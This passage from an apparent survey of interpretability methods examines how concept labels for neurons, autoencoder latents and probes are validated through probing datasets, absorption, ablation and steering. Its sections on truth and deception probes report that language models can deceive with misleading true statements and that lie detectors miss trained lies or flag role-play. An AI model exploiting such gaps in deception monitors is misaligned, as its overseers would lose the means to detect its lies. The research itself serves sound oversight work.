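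| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.07 | bus | 0.20 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |

Neurons 239 and 257 might be polysemantic, meaning they respond to both concepts. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels on the same collection, and they concluded that polysemantic neurons were not the explanation.

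This check is weakened by the collections' different names for the same objects. ADE20k apparently calls buses, airplanes and trains "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". At least 15 of the 69 neurons have the label "bus", "airplane" or "train" from Pascal, and in the published scores all 15 have an IoU of 0.0 for that label on ADE20k. A neuron labeled "bus" would score 0.0 there even if it responded to every bus in ADE20k.

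Another problem is that base rates differ between datasets. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The table shows how this difference would affect the score of the dog neuron from the first section, which fires on 60% of photographs with a dog and 2.1% of those without.

| Share of photographs with a dog | Coverage | Purity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
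| 5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 12% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The neuron responds to dogs in the same way in all three rows, but its IoU more than quadruples. Neuron 239 may be a similar case. Its IoU for "horse" is 0.17 on Pascal and 0.01 on ADE20k, and its IoU for "pool table" is zero on Pascal and 0.07 on ADE20k. A neuron that responds to both would produce such scores if Pascal contained few pool tables and ADE20k contained few horses.

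The study therefore gives good evidence that a neuron's label from one collection often fails to predict its label from another. It doesn't establish how many labels were wrong, because some may have been correct but incomplete. Merging the two vocabularies and scoring each neuron on all the photographs would help separate wrong labels from incomplete ones.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept vectors for the same 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Many directions can separate the same two groups, so the low similarity alone doesn't show that the two vectors track different things. Testing the vector from Pascal on photographs from ADE20k would be more informative.

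They advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. That makes sense for predicting how a neuron will behave on similar photographs, but such a dataset is also likely to preserve the correlations that the network learned to rely on. If most shovels in the training photographs were in snow, a probing dataset where shovels also appear mostly in snow can't show whether a neuron responds to shovels or to snow.

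### Latents that miss instances of their concept

A label can also fail because the unit stays silent on inputs that it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this for sparse autoencoder latents by generating new data for each one:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate the latent, including the 10 that activate it most.
2. Show them to a language model, without any description of the latent, and have it write 10 similar passages.
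3. Count how many of the new passages activate the latent. This share is the latent's sensitivity.

Leaving out the description prevents a latent from failing only because someone described it badly. In a test with human judges, 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

In an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2, 1,347 of the tested latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. The 82 are only 6% of the high-scoring latents, although Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. The researchers had already excluded 79% of the autoencoder's latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing when their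 examples were shortened. The excluded latents may be more or less reliable than the rest.

High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a label has high coverage either. Suppose all of a latent's top examples are requests for help making weapons, and someone labels it "harmful requests". The generated passages will also be about weapons, and the latent may respond to all of them but not to requests for help with fraud. To test the label, a researcher needs examples of every kind of harmful request.

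### Why some gaps are hard to predict

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied first letters, a concept they could check for any word. One latent for Gemma 2 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Instead, a second latent fired that responded to variants of the word "short".

The researchers call this feature absorption and trace it to how autoencoders are trained. Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing a layer's activations with as little latent activity as possible. Suppose the layer represents "short" as s + w, where s stands for "starts with S", w for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along s + w can do the same with an activation of √2, or about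 1.41. Once the "short" latent includes s, the general "starts with S" latent no longer has to fire on that word.

Absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others. It was more common in autoencoders that had more latents or allowed fewer to fire at once. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity under the same two conditions, which is consistent with absorption being one of the causes.

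Absorption makes the choice of probing dataset especially important, because the label doesn't show which cases the latent misses. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. If the probing dataset contained none of the missed words, measured coverage would be perfect. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses absorption to judge autoencoders, measuring it as the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents pick up.

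The autoencoder still contains the missing information, so a group of latents may cover a concept that no single latent covers. But a person who monitors only the general latent will miss that information. Chanin and colleagues warn that this matters most for uses that depend on tracking every instance of a behaviour, such as deception. A general deception latent might fail to activate on a particular kind of lie because a more specific latent has absorbed it.

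### Truth probes and negation

If a unit labelled "truth" or "deception" responds to a proxy, people may trust a model that is misleading them. Most of the evidence on such labels comes from probes that use a whole layer's activations.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network designed to predict whether a statement is true. They trained it on activations from the 33-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. They then tested it on scientific facts, a subject absent from its training data, and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

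| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Last | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

These figures are accuracies, and guessing would give about 0.5. Until it was tested on negations, the probe looked like a good truth detector that worked across subjects. On the negations, it was wrong more often than right. For the last column, the training data also included the original version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probe still did only slightly better than guessing.

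Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably responded to some other property that correlates with truth in the training data. The results suggest a mixture of properties. The truth of the statement without "not" can't be the only one, because a probe that tracked this as accurately as it tracked the original facts would get only about 18% of the negations right.

These probes failed, but their failure doesn't show that language models have no representation of truth. In response to it, *Truth is Universal* presents a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that models may well track truth, since doing so is useful in many contexts, but leaves open whether they do.

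### Deception or its usual setting

Falsehood and deception overlap only partly. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some language models reliably deceive by making misleading statements that aren't false. A unit that responded only to falsehoods would miss this kind of deception.

The opposite error may affect two linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They trained one on facts that a model completed honestly or deceptively, as instructed, and the other on scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper on the evidence for human-like misbehaviour in AI, that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge their probes may detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

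Gupta and colleagues tested this with responses that contain false or deceptive-sounding text but aren't meant to fool anyone, so any response that a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive. In one test, an actor rehearses a line in which a student gives a teacher a made-up excuse.

| What the model was doing | False positives |
|---|---|
| Being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", or reciting a line | 87% to 100% |
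| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating a lie | Below 36% |

This is strong evidence against the label "intent to deceive", but it doesn't show which label is right. "False statement" would fit the results for sarcasm and wrong answers. It would also fit the alien if most of the alien's answers were true, as in the published example, where it correctly names Russia as the largest country. But that label doesn't explain why one probe flagged almost all the peasant's answers and the other almost none. The wording of a lie also doesn't seem to be enough for the probes to flag it, since they flagged far fewer lies when the model was translating or paraphrasing them. The acted scenes may matter because they resemble the role-play data.

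The failure may come partly from a change in procedure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the first probe on facts with the ending cut off, whereas Gupta and colleagues averaged its output over the whole response. False positive rates also depend on the threshold. If real lies produced higher values than sarcasm does, a stricter threshold would help separate the two. Gupta and colleagues recommend validating deception probes on statements that are false but not deceptive, including honest mistakes, and caution that their results may not apply to other probes or models.

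### Truth when the model plays a character

When a language model plays a flat-earther, "true" could mean what is actually the case, what the character believes, or what the model would say by default. These three coincide in the usual training data. To separate them, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three language models for *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). Half came from the models as their default assistant, and half from the models playing one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician.

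In this form, a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction to play a character, so the researchers also placed the true answers after the character's instructions, as if the flat-earther had said that the earth is round. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially in this version.

To find out what the probes were responding to, the researchers built three more datasets in which truth and a possible proxy point in opposite directions:

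- For likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- For a character's belief, the instructions describe someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" while a wrong one appears as "[11]".

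Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many strongly tracked whether an answer was compliant or likely, which would be impossible to notice in data where the true answers are also the compliant and likely ones.

The researchers then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. This suggests that better training data can remove a known proxy. However, the compliance test closely resembles the conflicts added to the training data, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing the other two.

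### Labels that hold only within a domain

A defender of these labels could reply that a unit may encode a concept only in a particular domain. On this view, neuron 221 might encode songs in Quora questions and something else in novels, and a probe might track truth only in statements without "not".

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only in the region that one dataset occupies. As a rough test, they divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some relationships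 are global, but most hold in some datasets and not in others. Word frequencies are only a stand-in for concepts, and the words that passed most often in all four datasets were common ones such as "can" and "is".

Researchers could use this reply to excuse any failure. Evidence can refute it only if they specify the domain in advance, without referring to where the label happens to work. "Statements without negation" is such a domain, so a researcher can test the label on new statements of that kind.

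Even a label meant for only one domain should be tested against other features that occur with the concept there. The top Quora questions for neuron 221 are about songs, but they also contain quotation marks within quotation marks, and Bolukbasi and colleagues report that several other neurons respond most to that pattern. A researcher could write questions about songs without the quotation marks, and questions that quote a proverb or a film title in the same way. If the neuron responds to the song questions rather than the others, the label is right for Quora, whatever happens in novels. A response to the punctuation instead would mean that "songs" was only a proxy for it, even on Quora.

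The results from outside the domain are useful too, because a single rival description may cover both sets of data. For layer 52 of LLaMA, the accuracies that Levinstein and Herrmann report imply the following:

| What the probe might be tracking | Facts | Negated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Whether it would be true without "not" | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The two descriptions are equivalent for statements without negation, but the second does better on negated ones. This favours a proxy over a concept of truth that applies only to affirmative statements, although 0.63 is low enough that a third description may be better than either. Similarly, the single label "what the speaker believes" fits a probe that follows a character's beliefs, whether the character is the assistant or the flat-earther.

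A label that is valid only within a domain can still be useful to someone who can tell whether a new input belongs to that domain. That is easy to tell for film reviews and much harder for lies. *Did You Lie?* tested four lie detectors, including two probes that read activations, on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. The detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but both probes did much worse on trained lies. A developer who had validated a "lying" direction only on prompted lies could not tell from a low reading whether the model was being honest or was lying in a way that the validation data didn't include.

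## Experiments that switch neurons off or change their activation

A label that held up on every dataset would still describe only when a neuron fires. To find out what the firing does, researchers change the neuron's activation and leave the rest of the network alone. Let y(x) be the network's output for an input x, and y(x; a = 0) its output when a researcher holds the neuron's activation a at zero. The neuron's effect on that input is

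effect(x) = y(x) − y(x; a = 0).

Researchers can hold a neuron's activation at zero or another fixed value, which is called ablation. They can also increase the activation, which is called steering, or replace it with the activation from a different input. We can use a neuron's label to predict which outputs these changes will affect. For example, if a classifier of places uses a neuron labelled "bed" as a sign of beds, ablating that neuron should make the classifier worse at recognising bedrooms but not beaches.

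### Removing units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend most on the units that respond to a single class of image. They measured this preference with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. They then set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photograph, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a similar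 result for ResNet-50, where removing selective units harmed accuracy less than removing random ones.

These figures average over all classes, which can hide a large effect on one of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

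The winner's curse somewhat inflates the last figure, which depends on the largest of 365 losses, each measured on 200 photographs. But when Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer and removed random directions instead, the largest losses were smaller, even though a high maximum was just as likely to arise by chance.

They also found that alignment scores carry some information about a unit's role. They trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, given the unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 39% of units, far better than picking one of 365 classes at random. However, the classifier used all of a unit's scores, so the result doesn't show that the highest-scoring concept alone would predict the damage as well.

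Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. By Freiesleben's reading, removing a unit lowers a class's accuracy by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case, and removing all 37 of ResNet's "airplane" units would probably do little harm. But we can't infer the effect of removing units together from the effects of removing them separately. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

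In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined another network that classifies places, looking at both the concepts its units matched and how much accuracy fell when units were switched off. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other places, where guessing gives 50%, and its accuracy over all 365 classes.

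| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resort or not | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important units for ski resorts lowered accuracy on that class to 64.0%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on different images, so the selection of units can't explain the result.

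This comes close to meeting Freiesleben's challenge to find units whose removal destroys a concept's role in prediction. But the units were labeled "snow" and "trees", while the accuracy that collapsed was for "ski resort". The classifier has no output for snow, so the experiment couldn't directly test whether the network could still detect it.

A network that generates images doesn't have this problem, because the concept appears in the output. In a generator of church scenes, Bau and colleagues removed 20 "tree" units, and more than half of the tree pixels disappeared. Other objects stayed, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. These results are good evidence that the labels describe what the units contribute, but they don't show that only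 these units have that role, since some trees remained.

### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead asked whether a network needs to learn selective units. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

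A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α at −1, the average selectivity of ResNet18 on a small version of ImageNet fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, it was as accurate as the ordinary network. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting.

The penalty could have moved selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these had become less selective too.

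They conclude that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is convincing for the networks they trained, but it is limited evidence about concept labels. A perfect snow detector would fire for ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it could have a high IoU for "snow" but only modest class selectivity. Also, even if one network performs well without selective units, another may still depend on the ones it has.

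### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues tested these descriptions, first by observing whether a neuron fires on the phrases its description covers and on no others. They then used interventions to test whether the model uses the neuron to handle the described concept.

For the observational test, they drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each one:

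1. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The share that activated the neuron gives its coverage.
2. The researchers searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and the language model judged whether each one fit the description. The share that did gives its purity.

Average coverage was 0.64 and average purity was 0.50, with an average F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones contain information, but they are often wrong. A "days of the week" neuron fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so they didn't help identify the better descriptions. But all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens this evidence against the scores.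 The test also counts any activation above zero as firing, while Bills and colleagues' method mainly describes strong activations. A higher threshold might have improved purity and reduced coverage.

The intervention test uses prompts that the model always completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". The researchers run the model on a source prompt s, record the neuron's activation a(s), and insert it while the model processes a base prompt b. If the neuron carries the concept, the output should change to match the source:

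output(b; a = a(s)) = output(s).

For example, if the source year is 2000, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. Interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as expected.

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which together cover 27% of the neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Since one neuron might not be enough, they swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer to all of it, and chose the groups in three ways:

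- The neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions matched the concept with the highest scores did about as well as random neurons. Number neurons were the exception and did somewhat better.
- Random neurons served as the baseline.
- The neurons whose activations best separated instances of the concept from other words in the test prompts did far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of them produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

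The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

This is strong evidence against using GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence against the descriptions themselves, because a neuron can match its description and still fail this test. A neuron that fired equally strongly on every year would be correctly labelled "years", and the model might use it to detect that a year is present. But its activation would be the same for 2000 and 2023, so replacing one activation with the other would change nothing.

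The best-matching neurons succeeded in this experiment, and Huang and colleagues had selected them by how well their activations fit the concept, which is a kind of alignment score. So a good match did indicate causal importance here, provided that the researchers measured the match directly on the task's prompts and swapped hundreds of neurons together.

### Information that a network carries but can't use

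A concept can be present in a network's activations without helping the network do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by controlling the training data. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help them tell the examples apart. Other networks were trained on the same number of examples, but in mixed tenses.

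The researchers then trained probes to recover the tense of new sentences from each network's whole sentence representation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one type of network, the probes were right 82.8% of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both kinds of training. In an artificial task about the first letters of strings, the networks also retained information about whether the letter "c" occurred later in the string, even when the researchers inserted it at random. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

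These probes read whole representations, but a single neuron could also match tense just because the network inherited the information or because nothing in training led the network to discard it. The experiment shows that we can't infer from a successful probe that training gave the information a use. Tense could still influence the network's answers. For example, a network trained without present-tense examples might make more errors on them.

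### Describing a unit by what it does to the output

If labels based on inputs are a poor guide to function, a researcher can write labels based on outputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, do this for neurons and sparse autoencoder latents in language models, in two ways. One converts the direction that the unit adds to the model's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

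w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where v is the unit's direction, LayerNorm rescales it, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions. The other method raises the unit's activation on random texts and records which tokens become more or less likely. In both cases, a language model turns the resulting list of tokens into a description.

In one of their examples, a unit fires on text about business and competition and raises the probability of words about war. Neither its inputs nor its effects describe it fully, but together they suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

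The researchers compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, based on the inputs that activate the unit most:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, ordinary descriptions passed 86% of the time and the output-based ones 71% and 74%.
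- For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model wrote text, did the same for two random units, and asked a language model which set of texts fit the description. For one group of latents in Gemma 2, ordinary descriptions led to the right set 49% of the time and the output-based ones 56% and 55%, where guessing gives 33%.

Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best. The input test is lenient, since a unit that responds to water could pass with the label "boat" if the sentences about boats also mentioned the sea. The output test is noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, and amplifying a unit may push its activation beyond its normal range.

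In a manual comparison of 100 latents, the two kinds of description were similar for 41% and unrelated for 13%. For 23%, the output-based description was a broader version of the other, and for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among latents in general.

### Labelled neurons against random neurons

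Changing enough neurons will disturb almost any network, so an effect means little without a comparison. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (October 2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues compared labelled neurons with random sets of the same size. They examined three language models that accept sound and 24 labels for emotions, animal sounds, speakers' gender and spoken languages.

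To find the neurons for "happy", they measured how much more each neuron responded to happy voices than to voices with other emotions. They did the same for written sentences such as "The speaker feels happy", and kept the neurons near the top of both lists. They then played the model a different sound, such as an angry voice or silence, and shifted these neurons by

λ × (average activation for "happy" text − average activation for the other label's text),

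where λ sets the strength. If the neurons carry the concept, the model should report a happy voice more often than when the researchers shift random neurons. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering could make the model call every silent recording "happy". It did so for 20% of them without steering, and for at most 45% with any of the random sets.

The researchers compared each labelled set with five random sets and controlled the false discovery rate at 5% across the 72 combinations of model and label. They also switched off increasing numbers of neurons to see whether performance fell on the matching task before it fell on the other three.

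| Model | Labels for which steering beat random sets | Tasks that suffered first when their own neurons were off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7 of 24 | 2 of 4 |

After the correction, 42 of the 72 labels were significant, and about two of those may be false positives. The other 30 may include real effects, because five random sets give only a rough estimate of the effects expected by chance. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, which could reveal the spoken language even after steering, but the transcript doesn't explain the model's weak results for animal sounds.

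Lin and colleagues chose the labelled neurons because their activations differ strongly between labels, so the steering formula will usually shift them further than it shifts random neurons. Part of the labelled neurons' advantage in the steering comparison may come from how far they were shifted. Switching neurons off avoids this problem and gives more specific results. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition declined after the researchers removed about 1,600 emotion neurons, while the other tasks held up until they had removed about 72,000. One of the ten positive results, for gender in Audio Flamingo 3, appeared in only 39% of resampled datasets.

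Using text also helps test whether a neuron is tracking a proxy. Happy voices may be higher or louder than sad ones, but a written sentence has no pitch or volume, so a neuron that responds to both happy speech and happy text is unlikely to be tracking only the sound. It might instead promote the answer "happy". The neurons were largely the same when the sentences used synonyms of the label, which is evidence against their responding to the word itself, but a neuron late in the network could promote an answer whichever synonym led to it. Steering would succeed whether the neuron encoded happiness or only promoted the answer.

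Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, made a similar comparison for image models. Their units come from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's layers using a few active components at a time. For each of 50 image classes, they held ten components at their average activation. With CLIP, they obtained these accuracies:

| How they chose the ten components | Accuracy |
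|---|---|
| None removed | 0.60 |
| At random | 0.66 |
| Often active together with the class's main components | 0.50 |
| Strongly connected to those components | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.22 |

Removing components at random changed accuracy by 0.06, so the drops to 0.50 and 0.48 are not much larger than the effect of the procedure itself, but the drop to 0.22 is much larger. Activity at the same time was therefore a poor guide to which components mattered until the researchers combined it with the strength of the connections.

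### When removing a unit changes nothing

Suppose two units detect water, and a later unit fires if either of them does. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both leaves the network unable to detect water. Tests that remove one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Real networks contain such redundancy. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing two neurons together often does more harm than the sum of removing each alone. Morcos and colleagues found signs of copying in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units during training. When such networks were trained to memorise random labels, their performance held up until about that share of units was removed, then fell quickly, as we would expect if they contained just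 enough copies to withstand dropout.

Redundancy may also explain some of the disagreement about selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that one group confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result when they removed units one at a time, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many at once.

Other pathways can also take over when a unit is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this "hydra effect" as a case of overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If ablating a unit has no effect, the network can do without it on the tested task while everything else is intact, but may still use the unit when it is present.

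A concept can also be spread so thinly that no single unit matters much. Imagine 100 units, each with a correlation of only 0.2 with "deception", whose remaining variation is independent. The correlation between the concept and their average is

√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/100)) = 0.90.

A later layer that adds up the 100 units would have an excellent signal, even though each unit has a poor alignment score. Removing one unit would weaken the signal by about 1%. A distributed concept can therefore produce both a low score and an ablation without effect, so the two results are not independent evidence that the network lacks the concept.

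A unit can also score badly because the probing dataset contains nothing that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 latents that a public database listed as "dead", meaning no text in its collection had activated them. They wrote new prompts based on the latents' effects on the output. These prompts activated 62% of the latents from one part of the model and 9% of those from another. For most of the latents they activated, one well-chosen token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

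### When removing a unit changes the output

An effect can come from the intervention itself, because later layers may respond unpredictably to activations that they never receive in normal use. The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than holding them at zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that replacing part of a network's activity can switch on pathways that are normally idle, and that some causal methods return explanations even for random networks. Similarly, the autoencoders with largely random directions edited facts as well as fully trained ones did.

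Even a real effect doesn't show what the unit detects. A classifier trained on photographs in which boats are always on water may use the water unit from the earlier example to recognise boats. Removing the unit would then harm boat recognition, and a researcher who had labelled it "boat" would take this as confirmation.

Ablation alone can't correct the label. Setting a unit's activation to zero changes nothing for inputs where it is already zero, so the effect depends on which inputs activate the unit as well as on how later layers use its activation. If the test photographs show boats only on water, ablating a boat unit will have the same effect as ablating a water unit that plays the same part in the classifier.

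To tell the two apart, a researcher can use photographs of boats on trailers and of water without boats, and record both the activations and the effects for each photograph. The table is for a classifier that has an output for "boat".

| When the unit fires | What removing it does | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| On boats in both settings, but not on empty water | Harms recognition of boats in both settings | The unit detects boats, and the classifier uses it to recognise them |
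| On water with or without boats, but not on boats on trailers | Harms recognition of boats only on water, and makes the classifier less likely to see boats on empty water | The unit detects water, and the classifier uses it as a proxy for boats |
| On boats in both settings, but not on empty water | Nothing alone, but harm in both settings when similar units go too | The unit detects boats, and other units duplicate its role |
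| On boats in both settings, but not on empty water | Nothing, even together with similar units | The unit carries information about boats, with no sign that the classifier uses it |
| On boats on trailers and on empty water | Harms recognition of boats in both settings | The unit responds to both, and the classifier treats either as a sign of boats |

In the second row, removing the unit improves the classifier's answers where the proxy is misleading. Researchers can use this to find and remove shortcuts. Chen and colleagues did so on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is an easy but unreliable clue to the kind of bird, and outperformed earlier methods by 11%.

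The other outputs that change when a unit is removed also give evidence about what it encodes. The unit that Zhou and colleagues describe as sensitive to waterfalls also mattered for "fountain" and "hot spring", which suggests that it detects something broader than waterfalls, such as moving or foaming water. Similarly, we would expect removing a water unit to affect "lake" and "swimming pool", while removing a boat unit should make little difference to them.

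If the unit in the second row affected only "boat", it would still encode water on the similarity view, but on Millikan's account it might represent boats, and its firing on empty lakes would then be an error. Under either description, we could learn from the experiments when the unit fires and what its firing does, which is enough to predict the classifier's mistakes.
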